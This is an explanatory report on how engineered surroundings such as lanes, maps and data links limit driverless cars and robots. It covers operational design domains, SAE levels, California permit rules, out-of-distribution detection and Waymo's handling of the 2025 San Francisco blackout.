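# How far the physical environment limits what embodied AI can do

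## What does it mean for a machine to depend on its surroundings?

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a car, a robot arm or a drone. Most embodied agents in daily use work in places people have put in order. Roads have painted lanes, signs and signals, and warehouses have level floors and fences. A fleet of driverless cars also has maps, data links and staff on call. The term "engineered structure" covers all such things that people made or maintain in a place and that a machine relies on.

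Machines that rely on lanes and level floors may never be able to work without them, which would put a person who lives beyond the last paved road permanently out of reach. Or these features may only limit where the machines can work for now. To tell which is true, we need to know which part of a machine uses which feature, and what happens to that part when the feature is missing.

### Inside a driverless car

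Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, serves as the example here because it has described its system at length. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Other developers build similar systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe theirs in much the same way.

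The car's lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Radar measures distance and speed, and works through rain and fog. Cameras supply colour and text, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes their use in reading street signs and traffic lights. Much of what the cameras look for was therefore put up to be seen. The sensors also check one another. When a camera picks up a stop sign, lidar can help show that the "sign" is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021).

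Before Waymo begins service in a new area, its staff manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, and the company turns the recordings into a map of lane lines, signals, speed limits and stop signs (Waymo, 2020). The car finds its position by matching live sensor data to this map, since satellite positioning fails in tunnels and between tall buildings. Some mapping methods use the road surface, including its cracks and repairs. Robohub, a robotics site, notes that this is very accurate until fresh snow covers the road. Poles, trees and buildings also serve as reference points, but heavy snow changes their shapes too.

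A map can also include features that the place itself lacks. Parking lots often have no stop signs where drivers ought to stop, and Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* reports that Waymo's maps add "implied" ones. Waymo now calls the stored map a "prior", meaning information supplied in advance, which frees the onboard computer to work on whatever is new. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the driving model also produces its own detailed maps from sensor data. Neither account reports how well the car drives without a stored map, so it is hard to say how much the car needs one.

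Perception turns the sensor data into labelled objects, such as a cyclist, a cone or a parked van. In Waymo's 2025 design, a fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Based on geometry alone, the car would drive past, but the slower model can prompt it to turn round. Perception depends on things looking the way they usually do. Hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, so Waymo's mapping cars encountered human shapes there that would not cross the street.

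Prediction estimates where everything will go next, relying partly on rules that most people obey. If the map shows that a car on the side road has a stop sign, the software can expect it to stop and react early if the car is coming too fast. Planning then uses lanes, speed limits and rights of way to pick a path and a speed, and a separate program checks each proposed path against physics and traffic law.

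When the car's software meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer it or suggest a path while the car still does the driving. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives construction zones as a typical case. About 70 of these agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars. Remote assistance needs a working data link, which has a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. A car doing 30 miles an hour covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, before the agent has begun to think, so the delay would be a much bigger problem for remote steering than it is for advice.

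Indoor robots depend on their surroundings more obviously. One common warehouse robot is a low cart that slides under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker. The cart has very little to work out for itself, because printed codes on the floor give its position, a central computer assigns routes that avoid collisions, and a fence keeps people out. A robot vacuum cleaner gets less help from its surroundings. It has level floors, a charging dock and walls to bump into, and its downward-facing sensors detect the top of the stairs, but there may be socks in its way. A home robot meant to pick up those socks has a harder job still, because the objects it must handle are not standardised as the rest of the house is.

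### How structure replaces computation

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at a slant and detours round a pebble, leaving a track that looks complicated on paper. Simon proposed that the complexity comes from the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of dealing with obstacles, and another small creature with the same home might leave much the same track. Simon also applied the hypothesis to people, and chose to count a person's stored memories as part of the environment. By that reckoning, a robotaxi's map is part of its environment, even though the map is stored in the car.

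Simon's point was about explaining behaviour. Ian Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995), turned it into a method for engineers. Horswill defines an agent's habitat as the set of environments in which it works. The method starts from a general mechanism and replaces one part of it with something cheaper that behaves identically wherever a stated property of the environment holds. Each further replacement adds a property. If *g* is the general mechanism, *s* the specialised one and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ the properties used along the way, then the habitats *H* obey

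*H*ₛ ⊇ *H*_g ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

The specialised agent works in every environment where the general agent works and all the properties hold. It may also work in other environments, so if a property is missing, the agent is no longer guaranteed to work but won't necessarily fail.

Horswill's test case was Polly, a robot that gave tours of the seventh floor of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Polly had to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. The standard method was to match features between images from two cameras, work out distances from how far each feature shifted, and build a depth map. That took a lot of computing, and the lab's plain carpet had no features to match. Polly used one camera and relied on two facts about the building. The floor was flat, with obstacles resting on it, and the carpet had no visible texture while the obstacles did. So the program started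 at the bottom of each column of the image and moved up until it hit texture. The higher it got, the more free floor lay in that direction.

The geometry is simplest for a camera that looks straight ahead from height *h*. With focal length *f*, a point on the floor at distance *d* appears at

*y* = *f h* / *d*

below the horizon line, so farther points sit higher in the picture. (Horswill's proof also covers a camera tilted downwards, like Polly's.) Put the camera half a metre up, with a focal length of 100 pixels. The foot of a box one metre away appears 50 pixels below the horizon, and the foot of a box two metres away appears 25 pixels below. The robot does not even need the distances in metres. It only compares left with right, and any measure that rises steadily with distance will do for that.

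If the floor on the left is 20 centimetres higher, the foot of a box standing there one metre away is only 30 centimetres below the camera. It appears 30 pixels below the horizon, as would an object 1.67 metres away on a flat floor. A box 1.5 metres away on the level floor to the right appears 33 pixels below the horizon, so the robot judges the left box to be farther away and turns towards it, although it is nearer. The error is larger for a table whose edge is one metre ahead and 30 centimetres above the floor. The edge appears 20 pixels below the horizon, so the robot treats it as 2.5 metres away.

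A drop is the most dangerous case. If the lower floor is as plain as the upper one and the lip shows no clear edge, the program treats the space beyond the lip as more free carpet. Two cameras would not necessarily help, because a stereo system finds nothing to match on untextured surfaces. Horswill draws a cliff with such surfaces above and below, which a stereo system may not detect at all. A stereo system that copes with plain carpet does so by assuming a smooth surface wherever it has no data. The "general" method therefore also assumes a flat floor, and the assumption would appear in neither program's code, except perhaps as a comment.

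Horswill (1993) reports in *Polly* that the robot Polly ran for hundreds of hours in its usual surroundings on under a thousand lines of code, using images of 64 by 48 pixels. The steering program worked on every floor of the building that Horswill tried except the ninth, where the robot braked for reflections of the ceiling lights in the shiny floor. It also stopped for strong shadows. Its place recognition was more fragile. Heading west, Polly identified the kitchen from stored pictures in eight trials out of ten, but could not identify it after somebody moved the water bottles in the doorway.

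The analysis is useful because it shows which part of the system fails. A patterned carpet stops the texture detector from working but leaves the rule about image height intact, so a designer could swap in a colour detector, or fit both and switch between them. This approach may have limits. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepts that a creature can manage fairly sophisticated environments by tuning its perception to them, but argues that it can go only so far without concepts. Waymo pairs a fast component with a slower one that interprets scenes, which seems to address the same concern, though driving is a narrow task compared with what Kirsh had in mind.

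### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Horswill could list Polly's assumptions by working back through the program. A neural network comes with no such list because it learns from examples, and whatever the examples had in common can become an assumption.

The resulting problem, which engineers call distribution shift, is that the situations a model meets in use differ from those in its training data. A situation unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, which they class as covariate shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *x*, written *p*(*x*), changes, while the relation between an input and its correct label *y*, written *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the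 same. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model was trained on few dark, low-contrast images of pedestrians.

The conditions a system is meant for can differ from those its training data covers, as Hodge and colleagues show with road signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the intended conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the model may never have learned it because only a few training images contained it. A model can therefore be unreliable even within the conditions its developer specified.

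### Levels of driving automation

The usual terms for how much a vehicle does by itself come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The taxonomy sorts driving features by how they divide the work between person and machine.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
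|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task while it is switched on. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks there is a case that they drop to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which they ask for remote help. Waymo answers that remote staff only advise, and that the car can reject their advice.

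The levels do not measure skill, though people often read them that way. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because each follows a fixed course behind physical barriers that keep everything else out. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is much more technically demanding. Even "unlimited" is defined by what a human driver can do. A Level 5 car should manage whatever a typically skilled driver can reasonably manage, and may stop and wait in a white-out or at a flooded road. The "Conditions" column covers the environment. Its technical name is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system is designed to function.

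### Three kinds of limit

One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle designed to run only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. An observer cannot tell why it never drives at night. Its cameras may fail in the dark, which would be a capability limit, something the machine cannot do reliably. Or it may drive well at night but the base commander forbids it, which would be a permission limit, something the operator or a regulator does not let the machine do. SAE International says that a system's operating conditions generally reflect its technical capability, and adds in a footnote that they may also reflect business considerations such as revenue and risk management. The boundary of a car's service area is therefore weak evidence of what the car could do beyond it.

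An external stop occurs when other people's actions halt the machine, whatever its abilities or permissions, as when somebody steps into the road or parks a truck across the lane. These two cases work differently, which affects how far anyone can rely on them. The truck is a barrier, which, like a wall, bollard or net, stops a machine by force regardless of its software. A traffic cone is a marker, which a car could flatten and which directs the machine's behaviour only if the machine detects it and responds as intended. A person standing in the road is physically more like the cone than the truck, since the car stops because its makers built it to stop for people. A robotaxi spends most of its day among markers, whereas Simon's ant met only barriers.

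### Four tests of a real limit

A machine depends on a feature of its surroundings if it performs worse where that feature is missing. If a car drives as well on a bare road as on a freshly painted one, the paint is only a convenience. Horswill's formula is a reason to test this with trials in places that lack the feature, rather than infer it from the design, because an agent can keep working after the assumptions behind its design no longer hold.

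A machine outside its proper conditions may stop, or it may keep working badly and do damage. Polly braked for a reflection and stayed where it was. It could have kept rolling when it reached a drop with a plain floor. The same program causes both failures, but a person standing beyond the edge is safe only if the machine stops.

The range of surroundings in which a machine can work can change. A colour detector would have let Polly work on patterned carpet, and new training data, a new map or fresh road paint can let a self-driving car work in more places. If that range changes with each software release, a measurement of it needs a date.

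A limit may not hold if the operator means to cross it or the machine's objective lies on the other side. Nearly all the evidence about driverless cars comes from companies that want to avoid collisions and keep their permits, and that made their cars stop for cones and closure signs. Permission limits and markers look weak against an operator or machine set on crossing them, since both depend on somebody choosing to respect them. Barriers look stronger, though stopping a machine that can fly, climb or push harder takes a bigger one.

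## How do developers define where an automated vehicle may operate?

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developer designed it to operate in. SAE International's definition applies to a whole driving system or to a single feature of it. The conditions can include limits on weather, location and time of day, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". For example, a highway system may need engineered structure such as lane markings, a median strip and roadside barriers.

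A vehicle does not necessarily leave its ODD when a required feature is briefly missing. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the lines are hard to see, the system keeps driving by using its digital map and following the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

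### How to write an ODD

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also called ISO 34503, gives developers a shared format for writing an operational design domain (ODD). Its draft version, *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, including lanes, signs, junctions and road surfaces. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it opens and closes without changing its location. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself.

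Each group branches into finer attributes, and a developer who includes a broad attribute also includes everything under it. An ODD that allows "rain" without a limit therefore allows cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the developer has to state that limit in the ODD. Attributes can also depend on one another. In one of the draft's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A boundary can also include a time limit, such as two minutes of heavy rain. ISO leaves the choice of boundary to the manufacturer.

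A separate term, target operational domain, covers the place where the vehicle will actually work. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as the real-world conditions that a driving system may experience during its deployment. For a vehicle deployed in a city that holds a carnival every February, costumed crowds are part of the target operational domain, even if the developer never thought of them. ISO accepts in the draft that no practical ODD will list everything a vehicle may meet. It therefore asks for an objective boundary around the ODD, and for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses that boundary.

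### Testing a trip against an ODD

According to SAE International, a driving feature works as designed only when every variable in its ODD meets the design criteria. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes each condition as a statement *S* that is either true or false at a time *t* and a position (*x*, *y*). The vehicle is inside its ODD when

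*S*₁(*t*, *x*, *y*) and *S*₂(*t*, *x*, *y*) and … and *S*ₙ(*t*, *x*, *y*)

are all true. Shakeri's own example is a system that may drive on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Putting this into symbols exposes a small ambiguity. Shakeri's formula requires a speed below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 is inside the ODD according to the sentence and outside it according to the formula.

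The table below shows a short ODD for a city robotaxi and whether three trips fall within it. The ODD, the trips and all the figures are invented.

| Attribute | Allowed range | Trip 1, noon | Trip 2, evening | Trip 3, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped service area | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Road | Paved city streets | City streets | City streets | City streets |
| Rain | Up to 2.5 mm an hour | None | 6 mm an hour for four minutes | 1 mm an hour |
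| Visibility | At least 150 metres | 2,000 metres | 400 metres | 300 metres |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 35 mph, or 25 mph in rain | 35 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Other traffic | Road vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | In range | In range | In range |
| Data link | Working throughout | Working | Working | Working |
| Result | | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Trip 2 fails because of four minutes of heavy rain, although the other six attributes stay in range. A developer who had tested the car in such showers could allow heavy rain for up to five minutes, and the trip would then pass. Trip 3 meets every condition, but halfway along the route firefighters have laid a hose across the street. The ODD has no entry for hoses, so the trip passes whether or not the car's software can recognise one.

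A long list of conditions also cuts the time for which a vehicle can work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an ODD has ten independent attributes and each is in range 99% of the time. All ten are then in range for

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90% of the time. With fifty such attributes the share drops to about 60%. Real conditions are not independent, since rain, poor visibility and wet roads tend to come together. That helps the operator, because bad spells that overlap take up less time in total. If all ten attributes always went out of range together, the vehicle could work 99% of the time.

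The requirement met in the fewest places limits where an automated vehicle can operate. If a vehicle needs lane lines and half the roads in a rural district have none, at least half the roads are closed to it, however good the weather, the data link or any other condition. A single missing piece of engineered structure can therefore keep a vehicle that needs it out of a place.

### Inside the ODD but unfamiliar to the model

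The hose on Trip 3 is a problem because the ODD and the car's software represent the street differently. The ODD uses a few attributes that people chose and named, while a perception model works from sensor data and whatever it learned in training.

Hodge and colleagues draw three nested regions. The outermost, *W*, is the world, meaning all the data that the system could experience. *W* contains *C*, the operational design domain (ODD), which in turn contains *M*, the part of the ODD that the model represents. For a Level 5 system, *C* would fill all of *W*.

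A situation in *C* but outside *M* meets every stated condition, but the training data did not cover it adequately. The rare European road sign described earlier is an example. Hodge and colleagues also mark gaps inside *M*, where the data were adequate but the training did not use them properly. For example, an engineer might choose the training settings that give the best overall score and end up with a model that never learned one sign. Collecting more images may not close this gap, because the training data already included images of that sign.

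The nesting is a simplification. A developer can train a model on footage of snow long before it lets any car drive in snow, so the model's training may also cover situations outside the operational design domain (ODD). A car can therefore be capable of driving in some conditions outside its ODD.

### Who sets the boundary in California

In California, the developer proposes the boundary and the state approves it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April 2026. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain (ODD) of its vehicles and certify that it designed them to be unable to drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer also has to list the common conditions in which the vehicles cannot drive reliably, such as bad weather or certain types of road, and explain how it identifies weather that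 should make them stop.

To support an application for cars, the manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer also submits a safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

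Once a permit is in force, the ODD is harder to widen than to narrow. A manufacturer needs new approval, and usually another 25,000 test miles, to add areas, road types or hours, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or to drop a listed restriction. The DMV can restrict the area, hours, road types or weather in which a fleet operates, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Emergency officials can close an area with an electronic message, after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Companies can also tighten their own limits, as one did as the first remedy in a robotaxi recall over flooded roads.

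The approved conditions vary widely among companies. California DMV (2026) lists the permits in force in November 2026. Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system on certain freeways and highways, in daytime, at up to 40 miles an hour, but not in snowstorms, in heavy fog, smoke or dust, or on flooded highways. Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles, may operate at all hours in two counties south of San Francisco. Its limits are 25 to 35 miles an hour, light rain, and light to moderate fog.

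Waymo's ODD has far fewer restrictions. The *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road open to ride-hailing, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, and it confines the service to areas shown on two maps. The DMV last enlarged those areas in November 2025. Waymo may also set tighter limits than the approved ones at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather.

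Waymo's ban on driving in snow and ice appears to reflect a capability limit, though the company says it will not allow such driving "at this time". The boundaries on its service maps are harder to interpret, because Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable" to new environments but fully validates it before starting driverless service in any new area. A street just outside a boundary may be excluded only because that validation is not yet complete. SAE International allows non-technical boundaries even at Level 5. A vehicle that could drive on every road in the United States would still count as Level 5 if only legal or business reasons kept it from crossing into Canada.

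Some boundaries are also easier to enforce than others. The software tracks the car's position throughout the trip, so it can reject a route that crosses a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. A weather rule works only if a sensor or staff member detects the weather. Both limit what the car is permitted to do but don't physically block it.

### Weaknesses of the ODD, and some repairs

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a developer intended a vehicle to drive itself, but the vehicle can still fail in those conditions. SAE International acknowledges that its levels of automation have the same weakness, because the manufacturer assigns the level and no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. A system designed as Level 5 would not automatically lose that label if it met a road it could not drive.

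California's test miles add some evidence, but a large ODD leaves few miles for each combination of conditions. If a condition is present 1% of the time, about 500 of 50,000 miles will include it, and two such independent conditions will coincide for about five miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that demonstrating differences in safety statistically takes hundreds of millions of miles because severe crashes are rare. The required miles can expose a system that fails often, but they provide little evidence about rare and serious failures, so assessing that risk depends heavily on the safety case.

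The operational design domain (ODD) is still useful because it specifies the conditions a safety figure applies to. Lin and colleagues argue that a system's results hold for the conditions in which they were measured, and that any wider conclusion needs further evidence. Without a stated ODD, readers could mistake a good crash record from dry suburban streets for evidence that a vehicle is safe on mountain roads.

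Shakeri criticizes SAE International for never defining "operating condition" or "restriction", which means two engineering teams can interpret the same operational design domain (ODD) differently. Shakeri also objects that ISO calls its list of attributes an ODD taxonomy. The list describes roads, weather and traffic in general, whereas an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change.

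California's documents support the complaint. The DMV's current definition closely follows SAE International's but leaves out the word "geographical". Waymo's statement of August 2026 quotes an earlier state definition that lists geographic area first. The omission probably has little practical effect, since the list is open-ended and the DMV treats area as part of the ODD elsewhere in its rules. Formal statements like Shakeri's would remove some of this ambiguity, but they would still lack any attribute that nobody thought to include.

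An ordinary ODD also leaves out how often each condition occurs, which matters for testing. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% when those numbers are swapped. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, it would be 90.7%. Similarly, a robotaxi approved for dry and wet streets might fail more often in a rainy city than in a dry one, even with the same software and ODD.

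Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the ODD. An engineer specifies how often each condition occurs and how conditions influence one another, such as how the season affects temperature. An algorithm calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw their cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains. A representative sample gives a meaningful overall failure rate but contains few rare situations, so testers would still have to seek out the dangerous ones separately.

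Unlisted attributes are harder to deal with. Experts usually write the ODD early in development, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that the result is often incomplete, partly because it is almost impossible to work out in advance how all the parameters affect one another. They derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded set of conditions that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point. A new set of conditions *x* gets a score *α*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1 from each anchor, and the score falls with distance from that anchor. The method combines the scores from *n* anchors as

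*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

and counts *x* as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose that two anchors give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give zero. The total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. (These numbers are invented too.) If conditions known to lie outside the ODD score too high, the method shrinks the reach of the anchor that contributes most, and repeats this until they score low enough.

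A boundary drawn from data can exclude combinations of conditions that a simple checklist allows. A checklist with separate maximums for speed and rain, for example, allows both maximums at once, even though the system may never have handled that combination. The data-based boundary can leave it out if no recorded drive came close. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a case from aviation, so it is still unclear how well it would work for city driving. The method also measures distance only in the parameters that someone chose to record. If those are rain, speed and visibility, a street with a fire hose across it gets the same score as the street without one.

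## What does a driverless car do when conditions leave its approved range?

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when it meets conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD), so developers plan a sequence of responses. The car's software detects when a condition passes a limit. The car then drives more cautiously or sends a question to remote assistance staff. If the trip cannot continue, the car should stop in a stable state, called a minimal risk condition, and wait for staff to recover it.

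### From monitoring to recovery

Software must recognise weather and road features before it can monitor them. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could do this without special training. They collected ten pictures of each of 232 items that matter to an ODD, including signs, road markings and kinds of weather, and compared four models from 2024 and 2025. The models did best when the instructions defined each item and split the task among specialist roles, such as a sign expert and a weather expert. Most of the pictures show daytime scenes. On this set, the researchers measured only how often a model named the right item, so the results don't show how often it would report snow on a dry road.

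According to Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, ISO requires a car at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. An empty robotaxi can only do the manoeuvre, but it does not have to stop for every fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish a car that keeps driving in a reduced way after a fault from one that only brings itself to a stop. A car with a dirty camera, for example, might finish its trip slowly on quiet streets. Continuing can require different parts to keep working than stopping does, so designers need to choose between the two before they decide which parts to duplicate.

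SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify where the car should stop. Other drivers are much more likely to hit a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway than one stopped on the hard shoulder. Brettin and colleagues point out that SAE gives stopping in lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They concluded that such a stop can be unsafe.

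Remote assistance leaves a gap in this sequence. Suppose a remote operator is guiding a car through a construction site outside its ODD. If the connection fails halfway, the onboard system is left in a place it wasn't designed to handle. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote guidance only where a system on board could still complete a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

Remote staff can also give bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. All seven companies the office questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

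Recovering a stopped car can take several attempts. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls to a firefighter, who drives the car away. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes this procedure. At Waymo, only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to ten miles an hour.

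### Detecting the unfamiliar

A developer can add an out-of-distribution detector to catch things the ODD leaves out, such as the fire hose. The detector looks for input that differs from the training data. Hodge and colleagues review the main methods, which measure quite different things.

Distance and density methods compare a new input with the training set. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content usually get similar lists. The detector measures how far the new image's list is from the nearest cluster of training lists, or how many training lists are near it. These methods are fairly easy to explain to a safety assessor, but they often perform poorly on large or complex data.

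Another family uses the classifier's own scores. If a classifier gives each possible label *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. An energy detector uses the same scores but keeps their overall size:

*E* = −log(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

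Familiar inputs should have low energy. Suppose a classifier scores "bus", "truck" and "van" at 10, 2 and 1 for an ordinary bus, and at 5, −3 and −4 for a parade float. The softmax probability of "bus" is 99.95% in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same. The energy is about −10 for the bus and −5 for the float, so an alarm that triggers above −7 would flag only the float.

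Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image and then rebuild it. A network trained on ordinary streets should rebuild an unfamiliar scene badly, so the detector measures the difference between the original and the copy. Rule-based methods check the output against fixed constraints. For example, a rule might reject an object labelled as a pedestrian if it is moving at 90 kilometres an hour, regardless of the classifier's confidence score.

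A developer can build the detector into the driving model or wrap a separate program around it. The built-in version is more efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model it is supposed to check. A wrapper is more independent but needs extra computing.

An unfamiliar sight may be harmless, like a van with a strange advertisement. A dangerous one, such as a hose, may barely change the score because it covers only a small part of the image. Hodge and colleagues also describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms, many of which failed to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong. Cars sometimes drive into hazards they should have avoided, but false alarms are the main reason a car cannot simply stop whenever something looks odd.

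### Why a car does not stop at every alarm

Suppose, using invented rates, that one minute of driving in 10,000 falls outside a car's approved range, and that a detector catches 99% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the rest. Over a million minutes, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 minutes outside the range and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total minutes |
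|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Inside the range | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

About 1,099 minutes produce an alarm, and only 99 of those are real. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven. The detector is accurate, but ordinary minutes are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

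If the car stopped at every alarm, it would make a needless stop about once every 17 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make about 600 such stops daily, some in live traffic. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one minute in 10,000. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real cases. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set a target for false alarms at a stated detection rate, since neither figure is much use alone.

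Another option is to wait for a second alarm. If the detector's errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms from one in a thousand to one in a million and still catch 98% of real cases that last long enough. But the errors are probably not independent, because the float that confused the detector a moment ago is still in view.

The right response also depends on how common the problem is at the time. In a storm that puts cars outside their range for one minute in ten, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. It therefore makes sense for a car to respond to most alarms with something less disruptive than a stop, such as slowing down or asking staff, and to change that response when it has more information about the wider area. The hypothetical fleet would send about 660 questions over a ten-hour day, slightly more than one a minute. A few people could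 answer them, as long as the questions did not all arrive at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reported, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases a car also sends staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

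Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a backlog by sharply increasing the number of confirmation requests. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for confirmation, adding to traffic jams that the dark signals had already caused.

In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some signals were out from noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop requiring outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually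 drove on by itself, and people collected the cars in the remaining cases.

Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals, because the stops include cars stuck in ordinary congestion. The 96% figure shows that few cars needed collecting, but it doesn't distinguish cars that drove on after two minutes from those that drove on after forty. Waymo at first refused to release any of these numbers, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded that Waymo still declined at a city hearing in March to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

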